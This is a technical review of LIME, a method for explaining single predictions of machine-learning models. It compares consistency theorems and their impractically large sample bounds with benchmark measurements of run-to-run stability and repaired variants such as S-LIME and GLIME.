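# Theoretical analyses of LIME compared with empirical evaluations of local explanation methods

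## What does LIME do, and what would count as checking it?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's prediction on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. The explanation is a short list of features with their coefficients in the linear model, which show how far each feature raised or lowered the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited that paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

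LIME's popularity is no evidence that its list is right, but two kinds of research help answer that question. Since 2020, mathematicians have worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of altered copies grows. Other researchers score LIME and competing methods on benchmarks. The two approaches sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same explanation, and understanding why requires knowing what LIME computes.

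### Why explain one prediction

A large neural network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular output. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Explaining the Explainer* that a simple model cannot capture all the complexity of a complicated one, so it makes sense to describe the complicated model only near one input. This is why LIME's name includes "local". "Model-agnostic" means that LIME treats the model, written f, as a black box and uses only the inputs it sends and the outputs it gets back.

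Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can check that list against medical knowledge before acting. In their second example, they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on separately collected web pages about the same two subjects.

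They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The researchers in that study knew about the snow because they had put it there, but an ordinary user does not have that advantage. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) recall a model of death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk, presumably because hospitals had treated such patients fastest. A doctor who saw "asthma: lowers risk" in an explanation could stop the model from going into use. But LIME could also produce that line when the model had learned nothing of the kind, and the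 doctor could not tell the two cases apart from the explanation alone.

### How LIME explains a row in a table

LIME has versions for tables, text and images. The tabular version is the most complicated, and much of the theory concerns it. Suppose a model f uses ten continuous measurements to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and we want to explain its prediction for a 70-year-old. The patient's row of ten numbers is the instance, written ξ, and the number of features is d = 10.

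LIME first uses training data to divide each feature's range into bins. The default is four bins with boundaries at the quartiles, so each contains a quarter of the training patients. If the quartiles for age are 48, 63 and 75, this patient falls in the bin from 63 to 75. LIME also stores the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin.

LIME then generates n perturbed samples. For each feature in each sample, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability and draws a value from a normal distribution with the bin's mean and standard deviation, truncated at the bin's edges. (The released code picks bins in proportion to their frequency in the training data, which is nearly the same for quartiles.) Because LIME samples each feature independently, if age and blood pressure are correlated in the training data, the samples don't preserve that correlation, and some may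 describe patients who could not exist.

LIME sends each sample x_i to the black-box model and records the output f(x_i). For a classifier, this is the probability of one class. LIME also converts each sample into 0/1 variables called interpretable features. The variable z_ij is 1 if sample i's value for feature j falls in the same bin as the instance's value, and 0 otherwise, so the instance itself becomes a row of ones. A 62-year-old and a 30-year-old who are both outside the instance's age bin each get a 0 for age, so the fit that follows treats their ages as the same.

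Now the weights. If sample i has left the instance's bin on k_i of the d features, its weight is

π_i = exp(−k_i / 2ν²),

where ν, the bandwidth, sets how fast a sample loses weight as it differs from the instance. Distance here means only the number of bins that differ. A sample aged 62.9 counts as having moved away from a patient of 63.1, and a sample aged 74.9 does not.

Anything local about the explanation has to come from these weights, because the samples come from all over the data. A random sample shares the instance's bin on any one feature with probability 1/4, so it shares all ten with a probability of about one in a million. The code includes the instance itself as the first sample, but a typical run of 5,000 samples will contain no other sample that matches it on every bin.

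Last comes the surrogate model, the weighted linear model that LIME fits to the black-box model's outputs. LIME chooses an intercept β₀ and coefficients β₁, …, β_d to minimise

Σ_i π_i (f(x_i) − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j².

This is ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty λ on large coefficients. The default is λ = 1. Garreau and von Luxburg note that a penalty of that size makes practically no difference when the first sum runs over thousands of samples, unless the bandwidth is so small that nearly all the weights vanish. The user sees the β_j, which are the interpretable coefficients. A coefficient of 0.12 on "age between 63 and 75" means that in the surrogate model, being in that bin rather than one of the other three adds 0.12 to the predicted risk, but it does not give the effect of the patient turning 71.

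By default, LIME shows at most ten features. If the data has more than ten columns, the code fits a model to all of them, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients, and fits again. The mathematical analyses omit this selection step, so they describe the full list of coefficients rather than the shortened one.

### Text, images and the default settings

For text, the interpretable features are the distinct words of the document. LIME randomly chooses how many words to remove and which ones, then deletes every occurrence of each. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, then with equal probability either leaves each patch unchanged or fills it with its own average colour.

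Several later arguments turn on the defaults, which the documentation of LIME lists as follows.

| | Tabular data | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature is 1 when | the value lies in the instance's bin | the word is present | the patch is left on |
| Perturbed samples (n) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance from the instance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Bandwidth (ν) | 0.75√d | 0.25 | 0.25 |

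LIME's code for text sets the kernel width to 25, while the table lists 0.25. The two settings are equivalent because the code also multiplies the distance by 100, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*.

Sources give three different values for LIME's default bandwidth on tabular data. With d as the number of features, *Explaining the Explainer* gives 0.75d, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives √(0.75d), and LIME's documentation and source code give 0.75√d. For ten features, these formulas produce 7.5, 2.74 and 2.37. A sample that falls outside the instance's bin on every feature then keeps 91% of full weight under the first, 51% under the second and 41% under the third. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves its theorems for any positive bandwidth, so they hold whichever value is used, but a number calculated for the default bandwidth may be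 wrong.

Even at the true default, the most distant possible sample in a table gets two fifths of the weight of the instance itself. The text version discounts distant samples much more. A document with half its distinct words removed gets a weight of about 0.50, and one with nine tenths removed gets about 0.02. Neither setting comes from a theory of how local an explanation should be, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν.

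More samples take more computing time, because each one requires another query to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one from an image network.

### The usual rivals

Benchmarks usually score LIME alongside other explanation methods. Kernel SHAP solves a weighted least-squares problem very close to LIME's, but it uses no bins and chooses the weights so that the coefficients approach Shapley values. These values come from game theory and credit each player (here, each feature) with its average contribution over all possible coalitions. Gradient methods take the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to each input at the instance, which measures how sensitive the output is to a very small change in that input. Integrated gradients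 averages those derivatives along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the instance, and multiplies each average by the feature's total change along the path.

### Stability, consistency and faithfulness

Critics often call LIME "unstable", a word that covers several complaints. Knab and colleagues group together changes in explanations caused by small differences in the input, by sampling and repeated runs, and by the underlying model. They add that a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell which of these caused it. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to distinguish three properties.

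- Run-to-run stability: repeating the method on the same instance and model gives nearly the same explanation. Run LIME on the 70-year-old again with fresh random samples, and age should still have a coefficient near 0.12.
- Input stability: similar instances receive similar explanations. A second patient who differs only in being 71 should get almost the same list.
- Model stability: models with nearly equal outputs receive similar explanations. If engineers round the model's predictions to three decimals, the list should hardly move.

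LIME is consistent, in the statistical sense, if its coefficients converge to a fixed vector as the number of samples n grows. This vector is called the limit explanation and is written β^f because it depends on the model f. For example, if the age coefficient settles at 0.12 as n goes from 5,000 to five million, it is consistent, even if the model never uses age. Consistency also makes LIME stable from run to run once n is large enough, because two runs that end near the same vector are near each other.

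An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does. For example, if the model never uses age, a faithful explanation gives age a coefficient of zero.

None of the other properties guarantees this one. A program that returned "age, 0.12" for every patient and every model would be consistent and perfectly stable in all three senses, but its output would be worthless as an explanation.

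Faithfulness is also the hardest of these words to pin down. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for *local* fidelity, which means the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the instance but may fail elsewhere. That leaves open what to measure. One option is the surrogate's error on the perturbed samples, and LIME's code reports a score of this kind with each explanation. Another is whether the listed features are the ones the model uses. A third is whether editing the input changes the model's output as the explanation implies. An introductory post in LIME's code repository does this with a newsgroup message that a classifier assigns to atheism with probability 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to about 0.31, and anyone can check this by querying the model on the edited message.

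These measures can disagree. A surrogate may pick out the right features but get the size of their effects wrong, in which case it passes the second test and fails the third. Sometimes no explanation of the permitted form is adequate. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is everywhere in the picture, so no list of patches can express the reason. They also concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

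### Two ways to check

A theoretical analysis proves what the algorithm returns for a stated class of models. The basic result for LIME is that, for every model f in the class, the coefficients lie within ε of β^f with probability at least 1 − η once n exceeds a certain bound. Theorems of this form exist for tabular data and for text, and they include a formula for β^f. We can check LIME by applying the formula to a model simple enough that nobody disputes how it works, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree, and comparing the result with the coefficients a correct explanation should give.

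Garreau and von Luxburg defend starting with such easy cases by asking why anyone would trust a method on a deep network if it cannot explain a linear model. They are right that failure on a linear model counts against a method, but success there does not carry over to a deep network without a further argument. A theorem also holds only under its assumptions. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, these include a bounded model, continuous features, no ridge penalty and an instance inside the range of the training data. Most of these assumptions are mild, and when all of them hold, the result covers every model in the class.

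A benchmark scores the method's output on chosen models, data and metrics. The 2016 paper contains one, and many larger benchmarks have followed. Ribeiro and colleagues took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained two kinds of classifier that people can read directly, sparse logistic regression and decision trees. They restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words. Those words serve as the ground-truth explanation, meaning the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. LIME and three competitors, one of which picked words at random, each selected up to ten words for every test review. The score was recall, the share of the ground-truth words that a method selected.

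A test like this runs the actual software, with a finite number of samples and the selection step that the theorems leave out. It can also cover models too complicated for any formula, provided that someone can say what the right answer is or find a metric that doesn't need one. But the score is specific to the classifiers, reviews and metric used. Recall, for example, depends only on which words are listed, so an explanation that named all ten words but reversed the sign of every coefficient would get a perfect score.

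## Does LIME settle on one answer as samples are added?

Two runs of LIME on the same patient give slightly different coefficients because each run draws its own perturbed samples. Mathematicians have proved for tables, text and images that the coefficients settle on one fixed vector as the number of samples grows, so LIME is consistent. The theorems also give a number of samples that guarantees a chosen precision, but that number is far too large to use in practice.

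### What the theorems guarantee

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg proved the earliest result, which covers linear models and a simplified LIME. Their version draws each feature from a single normal distribution and weights each sample by its actual distance from the instance, whereas the real software counts the bins that differ. With probability at least 1 − η, the error in the coefficients is at most a constant times √(log(1/η)/n), where n is the number of samples, so the bound shrinks as samples are added.

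*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, which the same two authors revised in 2022, drops most of these simplifications. It covers the default weights, any choice of bins and any bounded model, meaning one whose outputs never exceed some constant M in size. Suppose there is no ridge penalty, and choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability η. Then there is a fixed vector β^f such that

P(‖β̂ − β^f‖ ≥ ε) ≤ η for every n ≥ N.

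Here β̂ is the vector of coefficients from a run with n samples, including the intercept, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the whole vector is within ε of β^f, so is each coefficient. The limit β^f depends on the model, on LIME's settings and on which bins the instance falls in, but not on the random draws. N is the larger of two expressions, and in ordinary use the larger one is

N = 2¹⁵ M² d⁷ p⁸ e^(2/ν²) log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) ε²),

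where p is the number of bins per feature and c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) e^(−1/(2ν²)). The constant c is the average factor that a single feature contributes to a sample's weight.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved the same kind of theorem for text, where d is the number of distinct words and N grows like d⁹ e^(10/ν²). In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved one for images, where d is the number of patches and N grows like d⁷ e^(4/ν²).

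In all of these bounds, increasing precision takes many more samples than increasing confidence. Since N contains 1/ε², ten times the precision takes a hundred times the samples. The failure probability η appears only inside a logarithm, so with ten features, cutting it from 5% to 0.005% roughly doubles N.

### How the proof works

The four papers use the same argument. Without a ridge penalty, fitting the surrogate model is a weighted least-squares problem, which has an exact solution. Put the interpretable features of the n samples into a matrix Z, one row per sample, with an extra column of ones for the intercept. Put the weights on the diagonal of a matrix W, and the black-box model's outputs into a vector y. Then

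β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy.

Dividing ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by n doesn't change β̂, so we can write β̂ = Σ̂⁻¹Γ̂, where Σ̂ = ZᵀWZ/n and Γ̂ = ZᵀWy/n.

Every entry of Σ̂ and Γ̂ is an average over the samples. For example, the entry of Σ̂ for age and blood pressure averages the samples' weights, counting a weight as zero unless the sample shares the patient's bin on both features. The entry of Γ̂ for age averages weight times model output, counting the product as zero for samples outside the patient's age bin. LIME draws the samples independently, so by the law of large numbers each average approaches its expected value. These expected values form Σ and Γ^f. The model affects only Γ^f, so Σ can be calculated once from LIME's settings alone and used for every model.

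The limit should therefore be β^f = Σ⁻¹Γ^f, provided that Σ has an inverse. For tables it has a simple one. Let a = 1/(pc), which is the share of the total weight that falls on samples in the instance's bin for a given feature. (With ten features and default settings, a is 0.27.) Then Σ is c^d times a matrix with

- 1 in the top left corner, which belongs to the intercept,
- a in the rest of the first row, the first column and the diagonal,
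- a² everywhere else.

Its inverse is c^(−d) times a matrix with

- 1 + da/(1 − a) in the top left corner,
- −1/(1 − a) in the rest of the first row and column,
- 1/(a(1 − a)) in the rest of the diagonal,
- 0 everywhere else.

The zeros appear because LIME samples each feature independently, which keeps the mathematics manageable. For text, the inverse is more complicated because the features are correlated. LIME first draws how many words to remove, so a document that has lost one word has probably lost others too. But LIME samples all words in the same way, so Σ contains only three distinct values, and Mardaoui and Garreau could invert it by hand.

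It remains to show that β̂ is close to β^f when n is finite. Concentration inequalities limit the chance that an average of independent, bounded terms strays far from its expected value. For text and images, the one for Σ̂ is

P(‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≥ t) ≤ 4d exp(−nt²/(32d²)),

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A similar inequality holds for Γ̂ if the model is bounded. Once Σ̂ is close enough to Σ, the two errors combine as follows:

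‖β̂ − β^f‖ ≤ 2‖Σ⁻¹‖·‖Γ̂ − Γ^f‖ + 2‖Σ⁻¹‖²·‖Γ^f‖·‖Σ̂ − Σ‖.

The last step is to choose n large enough to make both terms on the right small. The required n depends mostly on ‖Σ⁻¹‖, because it multiplies the errors in both terms and is squared in the second.

### What the proofs leave out

The LIME software differs in several ways from the version analysed in the theorems. One difference is the ridge penalty λ, which is 1 by default in the software but 0 in the proofs. A rough calculation supports Garreau and von Luxburg's view that the default penalty hardly matters. If all samples count equally and the features are independent, ridge regression multiplies each coefficient by nv/(nv + λ), where n is the number of samples and v is the variance of an interpretable feature. With four bins v is 3/16, so at 5,000 samples the default penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 0.1%. Garreau and von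 Luxburg also ran LIME 100 times on a linear model with each of three penalties. The results for λ = 0 and λ = 1 looked the same, while λ = 1,000 visibly shrank the coefficients. The formula predicts that a penalty of 1,000 would roughly halve them.

The penalty matters more when there are few samples or when the weights are small. With the default settings for images, a run has 1,000 samples, and a typical sample has half its patches off and a weight of about 0.50. The penalty then shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%, but with 100 samples it would shrink them by about 7%. When Mardaoui and Garreau lowered the bandwidth for text from 0.25 to 0.05, their formula for linear models predicted coefficients that were consistently too large. They attribute this to an approximation in the formula that assumes a large bandwidth, and suspect that the penalty also contributed.

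Omitting feature selection is a bigger problem, because it determines which features the user sees. Suppose LIME shows ten features, and the tenth and eleventh largest coefficients settle at 0.031 and 0.030. The list will keep changing from run to run until there are enough samples to resolve a difference of 0.001, even though both coefficients will have settled long before that by any ordinary standard. For tables, refitting on the selected features does not change the limits of their coefficients, because of the zeros in Σ⁻¹. For text it can, because the remaining words pick up some of the effect of correlated words that were dropped.

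The tabular theorem also assumes that every feature is continuous, which excludes yes-or-no features such as asthma in the pneumonia data. LIME samples these features slightly differently, and Garreau and von Luxburg expect that their analysis would change only slightly. The theorem requires the instance to lie within the range of the training data on every feature, so it does not apply to a patient older than anyone in the training set.

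By comparison, requiring boundedness rules out almost no models. A classifier's probabilities never exceed 1, and nearly any other model has a largest output over the range of the training data.

### How many samples do the bounds ask for?

For the pneumonia model with ten features, four bins per feature and the default bandwidth of 2.37, M = 1 because the outputs are probabilities. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, c is 0.936 and N is about 3 × 10²⁰ samples, or about half that with a bandwidth of √(0.75d). LIME's default of 5,000 samples took Ribeiro and colleagues just under three seconds for a random forest. At that speed, 3 × 10²⁰ samples would take about six billion years. A tolerance of 0.1 is not strict, since the age coefficient in the earlier example was only 0.12.

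The bounds for text and images are far larger still. The table uses the same ε, η and M for all three bounds. The document has 29 distinct words, like one of the reviews in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, and the image has 60 patches, the average in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments.

| | Tabular data | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable features (d) | 10 | 29 | 60 |
| Default bandwidth (ν) | 2.37 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
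| Exponential factor in N | e^(2/ν²) ≈ 1.4 | e^(10/ν²) ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁹ | e^(4/ν²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Samples that guarantee ε = 0.1 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10⁹⁵ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |
| LIME's default n | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Garreau and von Luxburg name small bandwidths as the main limitation of their theorem, and call the theorem "quite satisfactory" for LIME in normal use. The exponential factor is indeed harmless at the default bandwidth for tabular data, but d⁷p⁸ alone is more than 10¹¹ in this example, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing n. They use it to identify the vector that LIME approaches, and it is satisfactory for that purpose.

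### Why the bounds are so much larger than necessary

The theorems show that N samples are sufficient but not that they are necessary, and there are good reasons to think that far fewer would be enough.

The text bound is the easiest to analyze. A document missing half its words still gets a weight of about 0.50, but several steps of the proof replace the weights with the smallest value any of them can take, e^(−1/(2ν²)), which is 0.0003 at the default bandwidth. This leads to the bound ‖Σ⁻¹‖ ≤ 70 d^(3/2) e^(5/(2ν²)), or about 3 × 10²¹ for the document with 29 words. Σ is known exactly, and computing the norm directly gives a value just under 29. Since N grows with the fourth power of this norm, using the exact value in the rest of the proof reduces the number of samples from 5 × 10⁹⁵ to about 7 × 10¹⁵. That is still far too many to be practical, because the remaining steps also allow for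 the worst case and have to hold for every bounded model.

Mardaoui and Garreau conjecture that their bound grows too fast with the number of words. They think ‖Σ⁻¹‖ grows at most in proportion to d, which would reduce the d⁹ in N to d⁷. They also tried a review with 52 distinct words and saw no loss of accuracy compared with one that had 29.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui see little room for improvement with this method of proof, because ‖Σ⁻¹‖ grows in proportion to the number of patches. But that growth comes from the intercept. With d patches and a large bandwidth, the diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is d + 1 for the intercept and 4 for each patch, regardless of d. Users don't read the intercept as part of the explanation, so a theorem about the patch coefficients alone might require far fewer samples. Garreau and Mardaoui also warn against concluding from their slightly better rate that images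 need fewer samples than text, since they think the difference comes from the proof. LIME's defaults nonetheless use a fifth as many samples for images as for text.

Ordinary regression theory gives a more realistic estimate of the error. If all samples have equal weight and the surrogate typically misses the model's output by s, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly s/√(nv). For the pneumonia model with s = 0.3 and 5,000 samples, that is 0.01, so an age coefficient of 0.12 would usually come out between 0.10 and 0.14. The whole coefficient vector would typically be off by about 0.03, well within the tolerance of 0.1. Unlike the theorem's guarantee for all bounded models, this is an estimate for one plausible model, but it shows why a few thousand samples can be enough in practice.

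Simulations support the prediction that LIME's coefficients approach a fixed limit as samples are added. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on linear models with ten and twenty features, and the coefficients clustered around the predicted limit for both. They found the same for a model shaped like a smooth bump. Mardaoui and Garreau also used 100 runs of 5,000 samples to explain a small decision tree and a linear model on Yelp reviews, and the results matched the theory. When they used only 50 samples for the tree, the coefficients varied widely from run to run. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui needed only 1,000 samples per run to match their predictions for simple models of handwritten digits, although they did just five runs of each.

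All of these models are simple enough that a formula can predict the limit, and the authors judge the match from plots. By the same theorems, a deep network with bounded outputs also has a limit explanation. But its outputs may vary much more from one perturbed sample to the next, so 1,000 samples might leave the coefficients far from the limit. In practice, one can check this by running LIME repeatedly on the same input and measuring how much the answers differ.

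## How much does LIME vary between runs, and do the repairs work?

LIME's results vary between runs depending mainly on how many features it ranks and how much weight its samples carry. On a table with a dozen columns, runs of 5,000 samples usually agree on the top features. With hundreds of columns, or a picture cut into many patches, two runs may agree on fewer than half of the top features. Several repaired versions remove most of this variation, but some do so by estimating something other than LIME's limit explanation, which is the one it approaches as the number of samples grows.

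### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which compares two lists of top features by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. Researchers usually average the index over all pairs of runs. The index ignores the order of the features. Spearman's rank correlation takes order into account and equals 1 only when two runs rank every feature identically, but it counts a reshuffle among features with tiny coefficients as heavily as one at the top.

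Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two indices that run from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average percentage of selected features that two runs share, so the two lists above score 80. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the 95% confidence intervals for each feature's coefficient across runs. It is the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features. Visani and colleagues tested both indices on Italian loan data, using a gradient-boosted tree model and ten runs of LIME that each reported seven features. Both indices were high with well-chosen settings, but a poor choice of bandwidth and ridge penalty gave a different explanation on every run.

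A high CSI is only weak evidence that LIME's coefficients vary little between runs. If the confidence intervals are accurate, the intervals from two runs overlap about 99.4% of the time, even when each run uses few samples, because fewer samples make the intervals wider. The index drops when the intervals are too narrow, which can happen with a small bandwidth because the formula for the intervals counts every sample, including those with almost no weight.

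A newer measure shows how far down the feature ranking a user can trust the order. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explanation method 50 times on each instance and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They call the explanation k-stable if every pair of distributions among the top k features scores at least 0.9 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

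### What repeated runs have found

Complaints about LIME's instability often rest on old measurements. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists instability among LIME's limitations and cites five studies from 2018 to 2021 alongside its own tests. The first two rows of the table below also use old measurements, from *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), which used 1,000 samples per run, a fifth of LIME's default for tabular data. The recent figures come from *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) and *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026). Kendall's W, in the last row, measures agreement among several rankings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

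| Source | Data and model | Instances | Samples per run | Runs | Agreement between LIME runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Breast cancer, 30 features, random forest | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | Jaccard 0.90 for the top feature, 0.80 for the top five |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sepsis, 600 features, recurrent neural network | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | Jaccard 0.54 for the top feature, 0.34 for the top five |
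| Patel | Census incomes, 12 features, random forest | 120 | 5,000 | 5 | Median Spearman 0.944, median top-three overlap 1.00 |
| Lindl and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, InceptionV3 network | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Kendall's W 0.889 for the top ten patches |

In Patel's experiment the top three features rarely changed, so most of the disagreement was among lower-ranked features. The age coefficient's share of the total size of all the coefficients typically changed by less than half a percentage point between runs. Patel switched off LIME's bins to study a separate question, so these figures apply to a variant of the tabular method.

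Kernel SHAP did better in the same experiment, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.997 and about a fifth of LIME's variation in the age score. But it evaluated 1,500 combinations of features, each averaged over 40 background rows, so it used 60,000 inputs, compared with LIME's 5,000. Twelve times as many samples would cut LIME's random error by a factor of about 3.5, which would remove most of the difference.

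Conti and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same nominal number of samples on four tabular datasets and still found SHAP more stable. For a random forest, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on every instance in two of the datasets, and on 74% and 96% of instances in the other two. In the first two, SHAP's scores were practically identical on every run.

More features make LIME less stable, as the sepsis data show. The network's input is 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, and LIME treats all 600 values as separate features. A thousand samples is not many for estimating 600 coefficients, and consecutive readings of the same measurement may matter about equally, which would make them hard to rank.

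For images, the number of features depends on how finely LIME divides the picture. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a ResNet-50 network's classifications of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.43 with patches from Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm, 0.975 with a plain 4×4 grid, and 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text. When they filled the space between the boxes with increasingly fine grids, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Across the range they tested, from 100 to 8,000 samples, more samples always helped, but images divided into many patches needed far more. They do not report how many runs these averages cover.

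### S-LIME: keep sampling until the choice is safe

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the instability to feature selection. They select features with the lasso, which the 2016 paper recommends, instead of keeping the features with the largest coefficients. The lasso is a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients. As the penalty loosens, features enter the model one at a time. The next to enter is the one most correlated with the residual, which is the part of the black-box model's output that the current features do not explain.

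If two candidate features are almost equally correlated with the residual, which one the lasso adds next depends on the random draw. Zhou and colleagues show this with the noiseless function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. With 1,000 samples, the lasso picked x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs.

Their repair, S-LIME, tests whether a fresh run would make the same choice. Let Δ̂ be the gap between the two highest correlations. Each correlation is an average over n samples, so by the central limit theorem Δ̂ is roughly normal with variance s²/n, where s² can be estimated from the samples. The gap in a second run would have the same variance, so the difference between the two gaps has variance 2s²/n. The same feature should therefore win again with probability at least 1 − α if

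Δ̂ > z_α √(2s²/n),

where z_α is the matching quantile of the normal distribution (1.645 for α = 5%). The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw an initial set of perturbed samples and start adding features.
2. At each step, apply the test to the two leading candidates. If it passes, add the winner and go on.
3. If it fails, calculate z = Δ̂√n/(√2·s), raise the number of samples to n(z_α/z)², and start again.
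4. Stop when enough features have entered. If the required number of samples exceeds a preset cap, do one last run at the cap without testing.

If 1,000 samples give a gap of 0.01 and s = 0.3, then z is 0.75, and a second run would select the same feature only about 77% of the time. S-LIME would require about 4,900 samples. If two features matter exactly equally, no number of samples is enough, so the algorithm needs a cap on how many it draws.

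On the breast cancer data, S-LIME raised the Jaccard index for the top five features from 0.80 to 0.84, with a cap of 10,000 samples. On the sepsis data, it raised the index from 0.34 to 0.99, with a cap of 100,000. S-LIME could use up to 10 times as many samples as LIME in the first comparison and up to 100 times as many in the second, so these results don't show that it uses samples more efficiently. It does provide a way to choose the number of samples for each instance, whereas the theorems' bounds are too large to use for this.

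### GLIME: draw the samples that count

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes the variation between runs to LIME's weights. In its analysis of images, a sample with k patches off has weight exp(−k/ν²), or e^(−16k) when the bandwidth ν is 0.25. If the image has 20 patches, a typical sample has ten off and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with one patch off has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and the chance of drawing a sample with at most one patch off is about 2 in 100,000.

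When the weights are this small, the ridge penalty far outweighs the surrogate's errors, so LIME sets every coefficient close to zero. The user still sees a ranking, but it is based on minute differences between coefficients. Each additional missing patch divides a sample's weight by almost nine million, so the one or two samples that happen to have the fewest missing patches largely determine the order.

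Tan and colleagues' repair, GLIME-Binomial, draws each pattern of patches with a probability proportional to its weight and counts all samples equally, whereas LIME draws all patterns equally often and then weights them. GLIME-Binomial does this by switching off each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/ν²)). The average error it minimises is the same as that of LIME with those weights, up to a constant factor, so both approach the same limit.

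They also compare how many samples guarantee a given precision ε. Apart from a shared logarithm, the bounds grow like

- d⁵ 2^(4d) e^(4/ν²)/ε² for LIME,
- d⁵ e^(4/ν²)/ε² for GLIME-Binomial.

The first bound is the one proved in the appendix; the theorem in the main text has the larger d⁹ 2^(8d) e^(8/ν²). With 20 patches, even the smaller version is about 10²⁴ times GLIME-Binomial's bound. Both are upper bounds, so their ratio does not measure the real saving. But powers of 2^d do arise for a real reason when the bandwidth is small, because LIME seldom draws a sample close to the original picture.

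In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues explained a ResNet18's predictions for 100 ImageNet pictures, using ten random seeds for each. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Two random choices of 20 patches out of 60 would score about 0.2. GLIME-Binomial scored 0.998 with 1,024 samples.

That near-perfect score should be treated with caution, because at this bandwidth the sampling formula switches off a given patch only about once in nine million draws. A run of 1,000 samples on a picture with 60 patches would have less than a 1% chance of including even one altered picture. Without altered pictures, every coefficient is zero, so ten such runs agree perfectly. The scores at larger bandwidths are more informative. With 1,024 samples, GLIME-Binomial scored 0.77 at a bandwidth of 0.5, where each patch is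 off about 2% of the time, and 0.73 at a bandwidth of 1.

### Is the ridge penalty to blame?

Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default penalty negligible, while Tan and colleagues think it dominates the result. Both can be right because they assume different sample weights. The table shows the weight of a sample with half its features changed, assuming 10 features for tabular data and 20 patches for images.

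| Analysis | Distance | Bandwidth | Weight | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garreau and von Luxburg, tables | Euclidean | 2.37 (LIME's default) | 0.64 | none in the theorem |
| Mardaoui and Garreau, text | cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | none in the theorem |
| Garreau and Mardaoui, images | cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | none in the theorem |
| Tan and colleagues, images | Euclidean | 0.25 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1 |
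| Telnoff and colleagues, images | Euclidean | 1 | 0.04 | none |

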